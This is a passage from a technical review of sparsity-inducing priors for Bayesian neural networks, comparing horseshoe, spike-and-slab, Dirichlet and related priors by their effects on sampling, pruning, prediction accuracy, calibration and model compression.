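On the Boston data, the proportion of zeros also stayed close to the prior value of 1 − π for every π tested, so this sparsity mostly reflects the researchers' choice of prior. On three other data sets, the one-layer networks kept clearly more weights than expected under the prior. With π = 0.1, only 62% of the weights were zero on a data set about the energy efficiency of buildings, compared with 90% under the prior, so the data can override the prior.

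The choice of sampler also visibly changed some of the fitted functions. One test used networks with 100 hidden units and 60 noisy observations of a curve that had a sharp bump between two nearly flat stretches. The dense samplers added false oscillations to the flat stretches, while the sticky samplers followed those stretches closely with about 86% of the weights at zero. On a curve that combined slow and fast oscillations, however, the dense samplers were slightly more accurate. Each method was run only once on each curve.

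### The cost of exact zeros

The sticky sampler is slow. Arnstad and colleagues measured efficiency by the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same information. For estimates of the noise level, the ordinary ZigZag sampler was about 20 times less efficient than NUTS per gradient evaluation in the one-layer network and about 50 times less efficient in the three-layer network. The sticky ZigZag chains agreed in the larger network but mixed too slowly for them to claim full convergence. The Boomerang sampler, an alternative that moves along ellipses, stayed near its starting points in that network and did not converge.

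They also applied the sticky ZigZag to handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. It set 98% of the weights to zero and classified 98.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the dense ZigZag and 98.4% for ordinary training. These results come from a single 16-hour run, and the sampler was approximate because it estimated gradients from batches of 1,024 images. The run started from a pruned network in which 91% of the weights were already zero, and each weight had a 95% prior probability of being zero. The result shows that a very sparse network can classify the digits well, but it is weak evidence about how sparse the exact posterior is.

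In the digit images, the prior clearly affects the weights of pixels that are zero in every training image, because the data contain no information about those weights. Under a Gaussian prior, they keep their full prior spread and add noise to the predictions if those pixels are nonzero in a new image. Under the spike-and-slab prior, only 5% of these weights were nonzero. The sparse network was more robust to noise added to the images than the dense ZigZag network, but less robust than the network from ordinary training.

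Setting individual weights to exactly zero does not necessarily remove units. In a middle layer with 50 incoming weights per unit, if 89% of the weights are zero at random, only 0.3% of the units lose all their incoming weights. Arnstad and colleagues suggest priors that freeze whole units as future work.

They also describe two samplers that don't need bounds on the reversal rate. Fearnhead and colleagues' 2024 method, which includes a sticky ZigZag, moves in discrete steps and has a small bias that depends on the step size. A 2025 method by Chevallier and colleagues also uses discrete steps but corrects this bias by rejecting some moves. Arnstad and colleagues did not compare their sampler with either.

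### When a horseshoe posterior is not sparse

A horseshoe network fitted in the centred form or with a factorised approximation may keep many units active because of the fitting method, so a large number of active units does not by itself show that the data require them. Ghosh and colleagues found that their factorised fits used all 50 hidden units on some regression data sets. They suggest that the approximation shrank the weights too weakly, but also that the data may have required at least 50 units.

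Refitting with more units can help distinguish between these explanations. If the number of active units stays about the same as the network grows, they are probably needed to fit the data. If it rises with width, the approximation or the global scale is more likely to be the cause. Refitting with a structured approximation, or sampling a small version of the network, tests the approximation more directly.

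Sampling does not always restore the sparsity. Arnstad and colleagues sampled 16-unit networks that predict the age of shellfish from eight strongly correlated body measurements in the Abalone data. To their surprise, the networks had more effective parameters under the regularised horseshoe than under the Gaussian prior. A variational approximation can't explain this, because they didn't use one. One possible reason is that the horseshoe hardly shrinks large weights, so if the data support many of them, it can constrain the network less than a fixed-width Gaussian does.

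## Do trained networks use less capacity and predict better?

Horseshoe networks have usually predicted better than Gaussian ones when data were scarce relative to the size of the network, and about equally well when data were plentiful. Most also stayed accurate under heavier pruning, although the regularised horseshoe did not on the Abalone data. It is less clear how much the prior contributed to these results, because many experiments also changed the approximation or the overall scale of the weights.

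### Fitted curves from very wide networks

Ghosh and colleagues published the founding results between 2017 and 2019. On noisy sine data, their 1,000-unit network underfitted much less with a horseshoe prior than with a Gaussian prior.

They tested how network width affects predictions of a cubic curve. They drew 500 inputs between −4 and 4 and observed x³ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. They trained networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 units on 100 points and computed the average log-likelihood of the other 400. As width grew, the log-likelihood fell sharply for the Gaussian networks and more slowly for those with a horseshoe prior and the factorised approximation. Only combining the regularised horseshoe with the structured approximation, which lets a unit's weights depend on its scale, prevented the drop. In a 2017 version of the test with only 20 training points, Ghosh and colleagues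 had found a marginal drop between 50 and 1,000 horseshoe units, even with the factorised approximation.

All the average log-likelihoods that Ghosh and colleagues plot for the 2019 test are below −3, well short of the roughly −2.5 that someone who knew the cubic and the noise level would achieve.

The Gaussian networks underfitted partly because they combined weights of variance 1 with a factorised approximation. Ghosh and colleagues changed one of these at a time, using 1,000 units and 20 observations of the sine curve. When they reduced the variance of the output weights to 1/1,000 but kept the factorised approximation, the predictions still tended towards the prior. When they kept the variance at 1 but allowed correlations between weights in the same layer, the fit improved somewhat. A better approximation can therefore reduce underfitting without a sparsity-inducing prior.

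They also checked calibration on the sine data. A network is well calibrated if 90% of new observations fall below its predicted 90th percentile, and likewise for other percentiles. They trained on 200 points, enough for all the networks to fit reasonably well, and tested on 1,000 new observations. The regularised horseshoe with the structured approximation was better calibrated than the Gaussian network. The errors, measured as the average squared gap between predicted and observed proportions, were on the order of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of around ten percentage points. The test used only one smooth curve with a single input, so it is weak evidence about calibration in general.

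### Images and gestures

Results were similar for larger networks, although the horseshoe was compared with a stronger method. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 ReLU units each on the MNIST digits. They compared the horseshoe with a Gaussian prior and with a prior that mixes a narrow and a broad Gaussian for each weight, using factorised approximations for all three. They also included the matrix-Gaussian network that Louizos and Welling proposed in 2016, whose approximation allows correlations between the weights in a layer.

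All test errors were between about 1% and 2%. The horseshoe networks made clearly fewer errors than the Gaussian ones and about as many as those with the mixture prior, but more than the matrix-Gaussian networks. On this task, a richer approximation reduced errors more than a sparse prior did. Ghosh and colleagues trained the other networks with the settings from the original papers, while the horseshoe networks benefited from extra adjustments to the training procedure, so the comparison probably does not understate the horseshoe's performance.

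The horseshoe networks appeared to use only a fraction of their units. Most units had average incoming weights close to zero, while a few had much larger ones. As the layers grew from 400 to 1,200 units, the smallest units' weights concentrated more tightly around zero, as expected if the extra units were unnecessary. The networks with Gaussian and mixture priors had no such clear division between used and unused units.

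The priors also led to different features. First-layer units responded to edges at various angles under the mixture prior, which shrinks single weights, and to complete digits or several overlaid digits under the horseshoe, which shrinks whole units. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this may make the networks easier to interpret, but did not test it.

The gesture dataset was smaller, with 9,600 recordings of 20 people performing 24 aircraft-handling signals. Each recording was described by 600 numbers. Over five random splits, the horseshoe networks again had clearly lower errors than the Gaussian networks, and this time they were also competitive with the matrix-Gaussian networks.

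### Small regression data sets

The plain horseshoe predicted about as well as the matrix-Gaussian network on larger data sets but worse on smaller ones. This is probably because a small data set does little to restrain the large weights that the prior's heavy tail allows. Ghosh and colleagues tested the horseshoe on ten standard regression problems, ranging from 308 observations of yachts to 515,345 songs. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest data sets.

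The results of adding a slab support this explanation. With the same factorised approximation, the regularised horseshoe predicted consistently better than the plain one, with the largest gains on the small data sets. Only the prior differed between the two versions, so this comparison is some of the cleanest evidence in the paper that a prior affects predictions. The regularised horseshoe performed about as well overall as the matrix-Gaussian network, better on some data sets and worse on others.

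In further experiments, Ghosh and colleagues gave the networks 500 units and used the structured approximation. The regularised horseshoe network matched or outperformed the matrix-Gaussian network on most of the data sets, even with many of its units deleted. The very small global scale made such deletions likely from the start. Networks with two layers of 100 units often predicted better than those with a single layer of 500. On most data sets, the pruning rule removed more units from the layer nearer the output.

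### Decisions based on a learned simulator

Underfitting can do more harm when other software relies on the network's predictions. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks to predict how a simulated system responds to actions, trained a controller on each network in place of the simulator, and then tested the controller in the original system. The controller had to steer around an obstacle on a windy map in one task and swing up a two-link pendulum (acrobot) in the other. They used only 1% of the recorded steps to make data scarce.

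| Task and network | Prediction error, Gaussian | Prediction error, horseshoe | Reward, Gaussian | Reward, horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, 500 units | 0.187 | 0.058 | 975 | 995 |
| Map, two layers of 100 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 967 | 993 |
| Acrobot, 500 units | 0.924 | 0.558 | −157 | −108 |
| Acrobot, two layers of 100 | 0.710 | 0.656 | −23 | −18 |

The horseshoe networks had lower errors and higher rewards in all four comparisons. But on the acrobot, the number of layers affected the reward far more than the prior did. The two-layer Gaussian network led to a reward of −23, compared with −108 for the single-layer horseshoe network, even though the horseshoe network predicted more accurately. The results have no error bars, and the horseshoe networks also had the advantage of the structured approximation.

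### Sixteen units under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Arnstad and colleagues removed that complication by sampling every posterior with the same version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They compared a Gaussian prior, the regularised horseshoe and two Dirichlet priors, which divide each unit's variance among its inputs. This limited them to small networks, each with a single layer of 16 units.

Their main test used a function that Friedman introduced in 1991:

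f(x) = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅.

The networks received ten inputs, half of them irrelevant, and the noise in the observations had a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the root-mean-square error on new observations, averaged over five data sets of each size.

| Prior | Independent inputs, n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 | Correlated inputs, n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
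| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 2.55 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.85 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1.05 |

The sparse priors had a large advantage with 100 observations, but the errors were nearly equal by 500. However, noise accounts for an error of about 1 in every cell, which no prior can remove. For independent inputs and n = 100, subtracting the noise variance from the squared errors leaves about 5.8 for the Gaussian, 3.3 for the regularised horseshoe and 2.6 for the Dirichlet Student's t. At n = 500, it leaves about 0.32 for the Gaussian and 0.22 to 0.24 for the others. The sparse priors therefore kept a sizeable relative advantage, although the remaining error was small for all the priors.

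The Friedman function suits these priors well because only five of the ten inputs affect its output, and Arnstad and colleagues set the global scale assuming that four would. The Gaussian prior included no comparable information.

The Dirichlet horseshoe's weaker result at n = 100 may be partly due to a sampling problem, since its chains had by far the most divergent steps. When Arnstad and colleagues drew the variance shares independently, the error for independent inputs fell from 2.36 to 1.91.

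### Fewer effective parameters

At n = 100, the Dirichlet networks also had the fewest effective parameters, with both independent and correlated inputs. The Gaussian network had far more than the sparse networks when the inputs were independent. Among the three sparse networks, the one with the regularised horseshoe prior had the most when the inputs were correlated.

The versions with independent shares had many more effective parameters than the Dirichlet versions but predicted about as well or better, so a low count did not by itself mean better predictions. The counts also depend on the overall scale of the prior, and with ten inputs the Dirichlet shares reduce the average variance to a tenth. Arnstad and colleagues enlarged the global scale to compensate, but this made very little difference, which suggests that the uneven division of variance matters more than its total.

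On the Abalone data, which cover 4,177 shellfish, the differences in accuracy again shrank with more training data. With a tenth of the data, the root-mean-square errors in the predicted number of shell rings were 2.92 for the Gaussian, 2.58 for the regularised horseshoe, 2.48 for the Dirichlet horseshoe and 2.70 for the Dirichlet Student's t. With all of the training data, the errors ranged only from 1.95 to 1.99. These figures come from a single train-test split, so the order of the sparse priors could easily change with another split.

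The fitted functions nevertheless relied on somewhat different inputs. Arnstad and colleagues measured each input's contribution with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Shell length had an importance of 0.49 in the Gaussian network and 0.46 under the regularised horseshoe, but only 0.17 and 0.12 in the two Dirichlet networks. Shell diameter had an importance of only 0.03 in the Dirichlet Student's t network and about 0.3 in the other three. The body measurements are strongly correlated, so a network can be just as accurate without using length or diameter. A low importance therefore does not mean that a measurement is unrelated to age.

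### How much can one prune?

Pruning is a more direct test of whether a network needs its small weights. Arnstad and colleagues used two methods. One removed the smallest weights from each sampled network separately, and the other chose a single set of weights, based on their average size, and removed it from all the sampled networks.

On the Abalone data, when each sample was pruned separately, the Dirichlet horseshoe network's error stayed nearly constant until about 90% of the weights were removed, and the Dirichlet Student's t network's error until about 80%. The Gaussian and regularised horseshoe networks began to deteriorate at 40% to 50%. When the same weights were removed from every sample, the regularised horseshoe deteriorated rapidly, while the Dirichlet horseshoe held up best.

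On the Friedman data, networks with the regularised horseshoe withstood pruning as well as those with Dirichlet priors when the inputs were independent, but less well when they were correlated. The horseshoe's weakness on the Abalone data therefore probably has to do with correlated inputs. If several inputs carry similar information, a network can fit the data by spreading an effect over many moderate weights, and removing any of them changes the function. A Dirichlet prior with a small concentration parameter discourages this.

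This preference for a few large weights makes a network easy to prune, but it can also remove real effects that are weak. In a linear regression with ten inputs, Arnstad and colleagues found that the Dirichlet priors kept the truly zero coefficients closer to zero than the regularised horseshoe did, and also shrank the smallest nonzero coefficient, 0.2, more strongly.

### Accuracy and attacks on a tumour classifier

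Arnstad and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements of cell nuclei. With each of the three sparse priors, the network classified 110 of the 114 test cases correctly (96.5%), compared with 107 (93.9%) with the Gaussian prior. The Gaussian network had the lowest calibration error, at 0.027 compared with 0.029 to 0.032 for the sparse networks. The differences in both accuracy and calibration are too small to mean much.

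The networks differed more under adversarial attack. The fast gradient sign method moves every input variable by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's loss. Arnstad and colleagues applied it to networks sampled from each posterior and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

| Prior | Class never changed | Sometimes changed | Always changed |
|---|---|---|---|
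| Gaussian | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Regularised horseshoe | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 76% | 21% | 3% |

The Dirichlet Student's t network was the most stable, and larger input changes were needed to shift its predicted probabilities. The regularised horseshoe had no more fully safe cases than the Gaussian, but far fewer in which the attack always succeeded. These differences may arise because smaller weights make the output less sensitive to each input. However, the attack takes only one step, and attacks that take many small steps usually find more failures. The comparison also used only a subset of a small test set.

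### Smaller files

Some of the interest in horseshoe networks came from engineers who wanted networks to fit on phones and other small devices. By 2017, researchers had already pruned up to 99.5% of the parameters in common networks. That year, Louizos and colleagues removed whole units instead of scattered weights. In their horseshoe network for recognizing digits, dropping unneeded pixels eliminated 60% of the first layer's weights.

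They compressed the network further by storing the remaining weights less precisely. If a weight's posterior is wide, its later digits hardly affect the predictions and need not be stored. Their method averages the posterior variance over a layer's weights, uses that average to set the number of significant bits, and adds three bits for the exponent and one for the sign.

Suppose the typical posterior standard deviation is 1/16, which justifies about four significant bits. Each weight then takes eight bits instead of the usual 32. If pruning also removes half the units in each of two neighbouring layers, a quarter of the weights between them remain, and the storage needed for the weights between these layers falls by a factor of 16.

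Louizos and colleagues reported compression rates that were state of the art at the time, but compressing a network doesn't necessarily make it faster. They note that the convolutional layers of the image classifier AlexNet contain only 4% of its parameters but perform 91% of the computation. Pruning the other layers would therefore make the file much smaller but hardly affect the speed. Their final network also replaces the posterior with a single set of average weights, which discards the measure of uncertainty.

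Later work on compression has often used other Bayesian methods. Saha, Liu and Liang (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a spike-and-slab prior to estimate the probability that each unit belongs in the network, then prune according to these probabilities. They found evidence that the pruned networks generalised better in all their experiments. *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction* (2023) discusses the horseshoe for determining a network's depth automatically, but recommends a method related to the spike-and-slab prior because it takes less computation.

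### Generative networks

An implicit generative model turns random numbers into samples, such as possible next states of a physical system. It is easy to draw from but usually has no formula for the probability of an observation, so Bayes' rule has no likelihood to use. Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta (2026), in *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models*, replace the negative log-likelihood of an observation y with the energy score,

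S(y) = 2E‖X − y‖ − E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent samples from the model. On average, the score is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the data. They put a horseshoe prior on the network, with a local scale for every weight and bias. Their sampler alternates between approximate updates of the weights, based on noisy gradients, and exact draws of the scales.

They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the forces on its joints. It has four hidden layers of 100 units each and about 33,000 parameters in total. The table gives averages over five runs.

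| Observations | Normalised error, Gaussian | Normalised error, horseshoe | R², horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16,998 | 0.212 | −3.07 |
| 100 | 17,301 | 0.215 | −3.12 |
| 500 | 16,442 | 0.152 | −1.55 |
| 1,000 | 18,561 | 0.115 | −0.47 |

The horseshoe's advantage is very large, but the Gaussian network is a weak baseline. All its weights have a prior variance of 1, so each hidden layer of 100 units multiplies the variance of the signal by about 50. After four such layers, the outputs are typically about 2,500 times the length of the input vector. The Gaussian network's errors were in the thousands or tens of thousands, as one would expect from networks drawn at random from this prior, and more data did not reduce them.

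Neal's scaling would prevent this inflation, and the horseshoe can also prevent it by lowering its global scale. The test therefore cannot show whether the local scales, which make the prior sparse, helped.

The horseshoe networks were not accurate either. Their mean R² was negative in every setting that Sinha Roy and colleagues tabulate, including four other choices of scale. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. The results varied widely between runs. With few observations, ordinary training from starting weights drawn from the horseshoe prior also worked well, which suggests the starting values may account for part of the benefit.

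Their other test, a linear regression with 50 observations and up to 3,000 inputs, is weaker evidence of good prediction. With 3,000 inputs, their sampler reached an average log-likelihood of −1.612, far above the lasso's −111.5. But with a noise variance of 4, a fit that passes through every observation scores exactly −½ ln(8π), or −1.612, while the true coefficients would score about −2.11. The high score therefore indicates that the model reproduced the noise in its training data. They gave the global scale a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1, the default that Piironen and Vehtari warn can leave far too many coefficients active.

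### How small the tested networks are

By current standards, nearly all of these networks are tiny. The table counts all the weights and biases in some of them.

| Task | Hidden units | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone, sampled posterior | 16 | 161 |
| Friedman function, sampled posterior | 16 | 193 |
| Sine and cubic curves | 1,000 | 3,001 |
| Boston Housing | 500 | 7,501 |
| Hopper | 4 × 100 | about 33,000 |
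| Gestures | 2 × 1,200 | 2.2 million |
| MNIST digits | 2 × 1,200 | 2.4 million |

Lee, Ayed and colleagues pruned larger networks, with three layers of 2,000 units and about 9.6 million parameters. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that is small by today's standards, has about 355 million. The most reliable posteriors come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which was run on the smallest networks.

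A horseshoe prior would fit naturally in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adapt a large pretrained language model to a new task. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, built from a small number of simple components. The number of components is the rank of the correction. A local scale for each component could switch off those the task does not need, much as local scales on hidden units do in an ordinary network.

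Several 2026 papers pursue this goal with other methods. *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) penalises the size of each component so that some layers keep more components than others. Svirsky, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Train Less, Infer Faster*, adapt language models by learning which rows and columns of the weight matrices to switch off. They removed 20% to 40% of the parameters without a significant loss of accuracy.

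Bayesian versions of LoRA also require choosing the prior's scale. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, use a Gaussian prior and calculate approximately how far it moves the model's outputs before training. The effect depends only on the rank multiplied by the fourth power of the prior's standard deviation. Raising the rank therefore increases the effect, much as widening an unscaled network enlarges its outputs, and quadrupling the rank is equivalent to doubling the prior variance. On RoBERTa-large, setting the scale by this rule gave better likelihoods and calibration than choosing it by the marginal likelihood, and needed no validation data.

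## How do other priors limit capacity?

Choosing prior variances by marginal likelihood, the baseline in the LoRA comparison, is one of the oldest ways to limit a network's capacity. The marginal likelihood is the evidence as a function of the prior's scales:

p(D | λ) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w | λ) dw.

A very wide prior usually has a low marginal likelihood, and a very narrow one excludes the functions that fit the data, so the marginal likelihood tends to peak at an intermediate width.

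### One scale per input

MacKay and Neal developed automatic relevance determination (ARD) in the 1990s. It gives each input j a local scale, which all the weights leaving that input share:

uₖⱼ | λⱼ ~ N(0, λⱼ²).

A small λⱼ makes sampled functions almost flat in the direction of input j, and a large λⱼ lets them change quickly. Neal gave the scales a prior and sampled them together with the weights. MacKay chose the scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. His update sets λⱼ² to the sum of the squared weights leaving input j, divided by their effective number of parameters. The horseshoe prior that Overweg and colleagues used for intensive-care data also groups the weights by input, with half-Cauchy local scales.

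Suppose a single regression coefficient has prior variance λ², and its least-squares estimate is ŵ, with standard error s. Averaged over the prior, ŵ has variance λ² + s², so maximising its likelihood gives λ² = ŵ² − s², or zero if that is negative. If ŵ is smaller in magnitude than s, the scale λ is therefore exactly zero and the coefficient drops out of the model. An estimate of 2s keeps 75% of its size, and one of 10s keeps 99%.

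Optimised scales can remove weak effects entirely and barely shrink strong ones, even though the prior is Gaussian. But when the true coefficient is zero, noise pushes the estimate more than one standard error from zero 32% of the time, so about a third of the useless coefficients are kept. Using a single best value for each scale also ignores uncertainty about that scale.

### Laplace and group-lasso priors

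The Laplace prior has density exp(−|w|/b)/(2b), where b sets its width. Under this prior, the most probable weights given the data minimise the misfit plus the lasso penalty, Σ|w|/b. The group-lasso prior depends on the length ‖vₖ‖ of unit k's vector of outgoing weights vₖ, with density proportional to exp(−‖vₖ‖/b).

In a regression with uncorrelated inputs, the group lasso multiplies the least-squares vector for each group by

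max(0, 1 − t/‖v̂ₖ‖),

where the threshold t depends on b and the noise. With t = 1, a vector of length 0.8 disappears, one of length 2 shrinks to 1, and one of length 10 shrinks to 9. In a ReLU network, this type of shrinkage removes some bends from the fitted function and makes the others less sharp. The zeros occur only at the best fit, not in weights drawn from the prior or the posterior.

Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen (2026), in *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty*, trained linear classifiers on the MNIST digits with and without a lasso penalty. The penalty raised the share of coefficients below 0.001 from 10% to 38%, and accuracy hardly changed (91.8% versus 91.7%).

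### Optimising only the local scales

Rosa and colleagues also combined a horseshoe-like hierarchy with something close to MacKay's approach. They maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(weights and global scales) − γ KL(local scales),

where each KL term measures how far that part of the approximation has moved from its prior. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary variational objective. They set γ to 10⁻⁹ in their regressions and neural networks. The local scales then follow the data almost regardless of their prior, and each one settles near a single value. The researchers show that in the exact version of this scheme, letting γ go to zero leads to the scales with the highest marginal likelihood.

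They compared this method with the lasso and the horseshoe in linear regressions with 400 inputs and 405 observations. The nonzero coefficients had sizes from 1 to 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the expected test error of any method is at least about 1. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

| Nonzero coefficients | Test error: lasso | Horseshoe | Optimised scales | True zeros estimated below 0.001: lasso | Horseshoe | Optimised scales |
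|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 92% | 22% | 84% |
| 100 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 52% | 3% | 86% |
| 200 | 5.05 | 2.37 | 1.60 | 5% | 1% | 88% |

The horseshoe predicted better than the lasso in every row, and its lead was largest when half the coefficients were nonzero. The lasso shrinks large coefficients too, so a penalty strong enough to remove 200 useless coefficients would also distort 200 useful ones. Optimising the scales gave the best predictions in the two denser problems and the worst in the sparsest. The horseshoe had a C⁺(0, 1) prior on its global scale, the default that Piironen and Vehtari advise against, so a better-chosen scale might have narrowed the gap.

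The neural-network comparison is cleaner, because the horseshoe network and the network with optimised scales differ only in γ. Rosa and colleagues fitted networks with two hidden layers to noisy observations of sin(x). The Gaussian and horseshoe networks fitted poorly when data were scarce or the layers were wide. The network with optimised scales followed the curve in every setting tried, with three active units in the first layer and usually two in the second.

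On MNIST, the horseshoe and optimised-scale networks were about equally accurate, and both beat the Gaussian network. As the initial width rose from 50 to 1,600 units per layer, the optimised-scale network kept between 26 and 36 units in its first layer and between 15 and 32 in its second. Its accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 97.9%.

The horseshoe prior allows such compact networks, but the ordinary variational fit did not produce them. All the networks used factorised approximations, which often shrink horseshoe units too little. The comparison did not include the structured approximation of Ghosh and colleagues, which might also have produced a smaller network.

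### Spike-and-slab priors

A spike-and-slab prior gives exact zeros positive probability:

p(w) = (1 − π) δ₀(w) + π N(w; 0, c²).

Here δ₀, the spike, is a point mass at zero, and π is the prior probability that the weight is nonzero. A nonzero weight comes from the slab, a Gaussian of width c.

If every weight has its own spike, sampled functions become simpler faster than π falls. In a ReLU network with one input, a unit produces a bend only if its input and output weights are both nonzero, which has probability π². With 100 hidden units and π = 0.3, functions have nine bends on average. With π = 0.1, they have one on average, and 37% have none.

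Each weight can be on or off, so d weights have 2ᵈ possible patterns. The 161 weights and biases of the small Abalone network would have about 3 × 10⁴⁸. Bhadra and colleagues explain that there is no good way to avoid sampling these on-off indicators, so exploring the whole posterior takes an extreme amount of computation. They cite avoiding this sampling as a computational advantage of continuous priors such as the horseshoe.

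Hubin and Storvik (2024) avoid the search by using variational inference. Their networks multiply every weight by an on-off variable, and the approximation learns a separate probability for each variable. Arnstad and colleagues compared this method with their sticky sampler. On the curve with a sharp bump, the variational method set 95% of the weights to zero, while the sticky samplers set 85% to 87% to zero. Its test error was 0.111, compared with 0.109 for the sticky samplers and 0.115 to 0.116 for the dense samplers.

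The variational networks had larger errors than the samplers on all four regression data sets in that study. Their uncertainty estimates were still reasonable, since their 90% intervals on the Boston data contained 92% of the test values with one hidden layer and 89% with three. In 2026 Høyheim, Hubin and colleagues extended the on-off networks with connections that carry inputs directly to later layers. Arnstad and colleagues suggest that adding such connections to their method could make the networks even sparser.

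### The log-uniform prior

Variational dropout multiplies each weight by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and learns the variance of that noise. If the learned noise is much larger than the weight itself, the weight carries little information and one can delete it. The prior behind the method is log-uniform:

p(w) ∝ 1/|w|.

The log-uniform prior treats all orders of magnitude alike, so a weight's size is as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. Arnstad and colleagues note in their work on Dirichlet priors that Molchanov and colleagues showed in 2017 that this prior produces extremely sparse networks with a negligible loss of accuracy.

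The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and Hron and colleagues objected in 2018 that the posterior is improper too. When a weight is close to zero, the likelihood hardly depends on it, so the posterior density still behaves like 1/|w|. The area under 1/|w| between ε and 0.1 is ln(0.1/ε), which is 11.5 for ε = 10⁻⁶, 25.3 for ε = 10⁻¹², and grows without limit as ε approaches 0. More data cannot fix this as long as the network has a nonzero likelihood with the weight set to zero.

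The horseshoe avoids this problem because the area under its peak at zero is finite. Variational dropout may still be a good way to prune a network, but one cannot draw function samples from its prior, and its error bands do not approximate any true posterior.

### Variances that fall from unit to unit

Sell and Singh (2023) limit capacity with Gaussian weights whose variances fall from one unit to the next. In a simple version with one hidden layer, the output weights are

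vₖ ~ N(0, σᵥ²/k^α), with α > 1.

The total variance stays finite however many units the network has. With α = 2, the first unit accounts for 61% of it and the first ten for 94%, which is also the typical division in a wide horseshoe network. Since one unit can have a large effect at any width, the wide limit is again a mixture of Gaussian processes.

The random functions are still much less extreme than the horseshoe's, because the first unit's variance is always σᵥ², while the largest horseshoe unit is occasionally hundreds of times larger than usual. Pruning is simple because one can drop the units at the end of the list.

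Sell and Singh designed the prior for samplers that work on functions with infinitely many parameters, and showed that the acceptance rate of such a sampler does not fall to zero as the network widens. But the user must fix the rate of decay in advance. If fitting the data requires 50 equally important units, the prior penalizes large weights more heavily on each successive unit, whereas a horseshoe can give any unit a large scale.

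### Shrinking a function towards a simple family

Priors can also limit the shape of the function directly. The functional horseshoe of Shin, Bhattacharya and Johnson (2016), in *Functional Horseshoe Priors for Subspace Shrinkage*, pulls a flexible curve towards a simple family, such as straight lines. The curve is a spline, a weighted sum of k fixed smooth bumps with coefficients β. Let f be its values at the data points and f₀ the values of the closest member of the family. The prior is

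p(β | τ) ∝ τ^(−(k−d)) exp(−‖f − f₀‖² / (2σ²τ²)),

where d is the dimension of the family (2 for straight lines). A small τ penalises departures from the family but leaves the choice of line free. With κ = 1/(1 + τ²), the posterior mean of the function is

(1 − κ) × (spline fit) + κ × (straight-line fit).

If τ has a half-Cauchy prior, κ has the horseshoe's U-shaped distribution. Suppose a spline has eight coefficients, and the squared differences between its fit and the line sum to 6σ², the average from noise alone. The posterior mean of κ is then about 0.78. If they sum to 200σ², the posterior mean is about 0.04, and the spline fit barely changes.

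In simulations with 200 to 1,000 observations, Shin and colleagues found that this prior gave 71% to 78% less error than the plain spline when the true function was a straight line. When the true function was a quadratic or a sine curve, which the prior does not favor, the two errors were within about 2% of each other.

They also drew random curves from a Gaussian process with and without a pull towards straight lines. The curves drawn without the pull were jagged, and those drawn with it were nearly straight. However, the settings gave κ a 99.96% prior probability of exceeding 0.95, compared with 14% under the half-Cauchy prior, so the nearly straight curves mostly reflect those settings.

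The spline has only one κ for the whole function, and no local scales. If a curve is straight apart from one large bump, the bump lowers κ everywhere, so the spline can follow noise along the straight parts. A horseshoe prior on the weights of a ReLU network can keep the few bends needed for the bump and shrink the rest.

### Matching and penalising a network's predictions

Tran and colleagues (2022) let the user choose a Gaussian process with suitable function samples, then adjust the weight prior until the network's samples resemble them. If ψ stands for the adjustable settings of the weight prior, the method minimises

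distance[network values at X under ψ, Gaussian-process values at X],

averaged over sets of inputs X. A Gaussian process is easier to specify than a weight prior because its settings have a visible effect on the curve. With the covariance exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), a random function crosses zero about 0.3 times per unit of length when ℓ = 1 and 3.2 times when ℓ = 0.1. The match limits how quickly and how far the functions vary, but it does not make any weights zero.

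Nalisnick and colleagues (2021) compare the network's predictions with those of a simpler reference model. Their predictive complexity prior, as Arnstad and colleagues summarise it, penalises large differences between the two. If Δ(τ) is the divergence between the two sets of predictions at scale τ, a prior on Δ gives a prior on τ by a change of variables:

p(τ) = p(Δ(τ)) |dΔ/dτ|.

When both models predict a Gaussian with noise σ, the divergence Δ at one input is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². For σ = 0.2, a difference of 0.2 gives Δ = 0.5 and a difference of 1 gives Δ = 12.5. Under an exponential prior on Δ with mean 1, the density at 12.5 is e¹² (about 160,000) times lower than at 0.5. Sampled functions therefore stay close to the reference model, relative to σ.

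### Should capacity be controlled through weights or functions?

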